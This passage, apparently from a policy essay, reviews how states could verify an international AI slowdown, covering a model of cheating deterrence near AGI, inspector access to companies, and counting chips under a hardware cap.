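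In the model, mutual restraint depends on each government overseeing its own companies, because a government that can't see what its companies are doing can't prove its compliance to anyone else. Fear of a catastrophe that would also harm the cheater deters some violations, but a state that cheats mainly to reach AGI first is deterred only if it expects its rival to find out.

Detection deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish a violation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state gains 2 units a month from cheating until its rival finds out, and then loses 1 unit a month until AGI arrives. If detection takes three months, the state gains 6 units before it is caught, so it comes out ahead if AGI is less than nine months away when it starts cheating. If detection takes one month, it comes out ahead only if AGI is less than three months away.

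Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend that states set up registries and audits early and agree in advance on consequences that would continue after AGI arrives. They use a model to identify conditions for restraint, but they do not show that the United States and China meet them.

### The case that hardware limits are already checkable

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for new technology because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of chip use. That access would give inspectors strong evidence about declared projects, but would also expose nearly everything Daley expects governments to protect.

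Inspectors need much less access to check a hardware cap. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and general location of computing resources among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, concludes that rules on how data centres develop and run AI could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. According to the report, technical and political barriers are likely to prevent agreement on some other activities.

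Inspectors can count chips whatever their owners use them for. An article from the US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology. That is a good reason to expect a cap on chips to do more economic harm than a cap on missiles, since chips also have civilian uses.

There is therefore a strong case that inspectors can check large stocks of chips at declared sites. Hidden stocks are the remaining weakness, and how much they matter depends on the size of the cap. A secret site with 100,000 chips would double the frozen party's fleet but hold only about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in the worldwide count.
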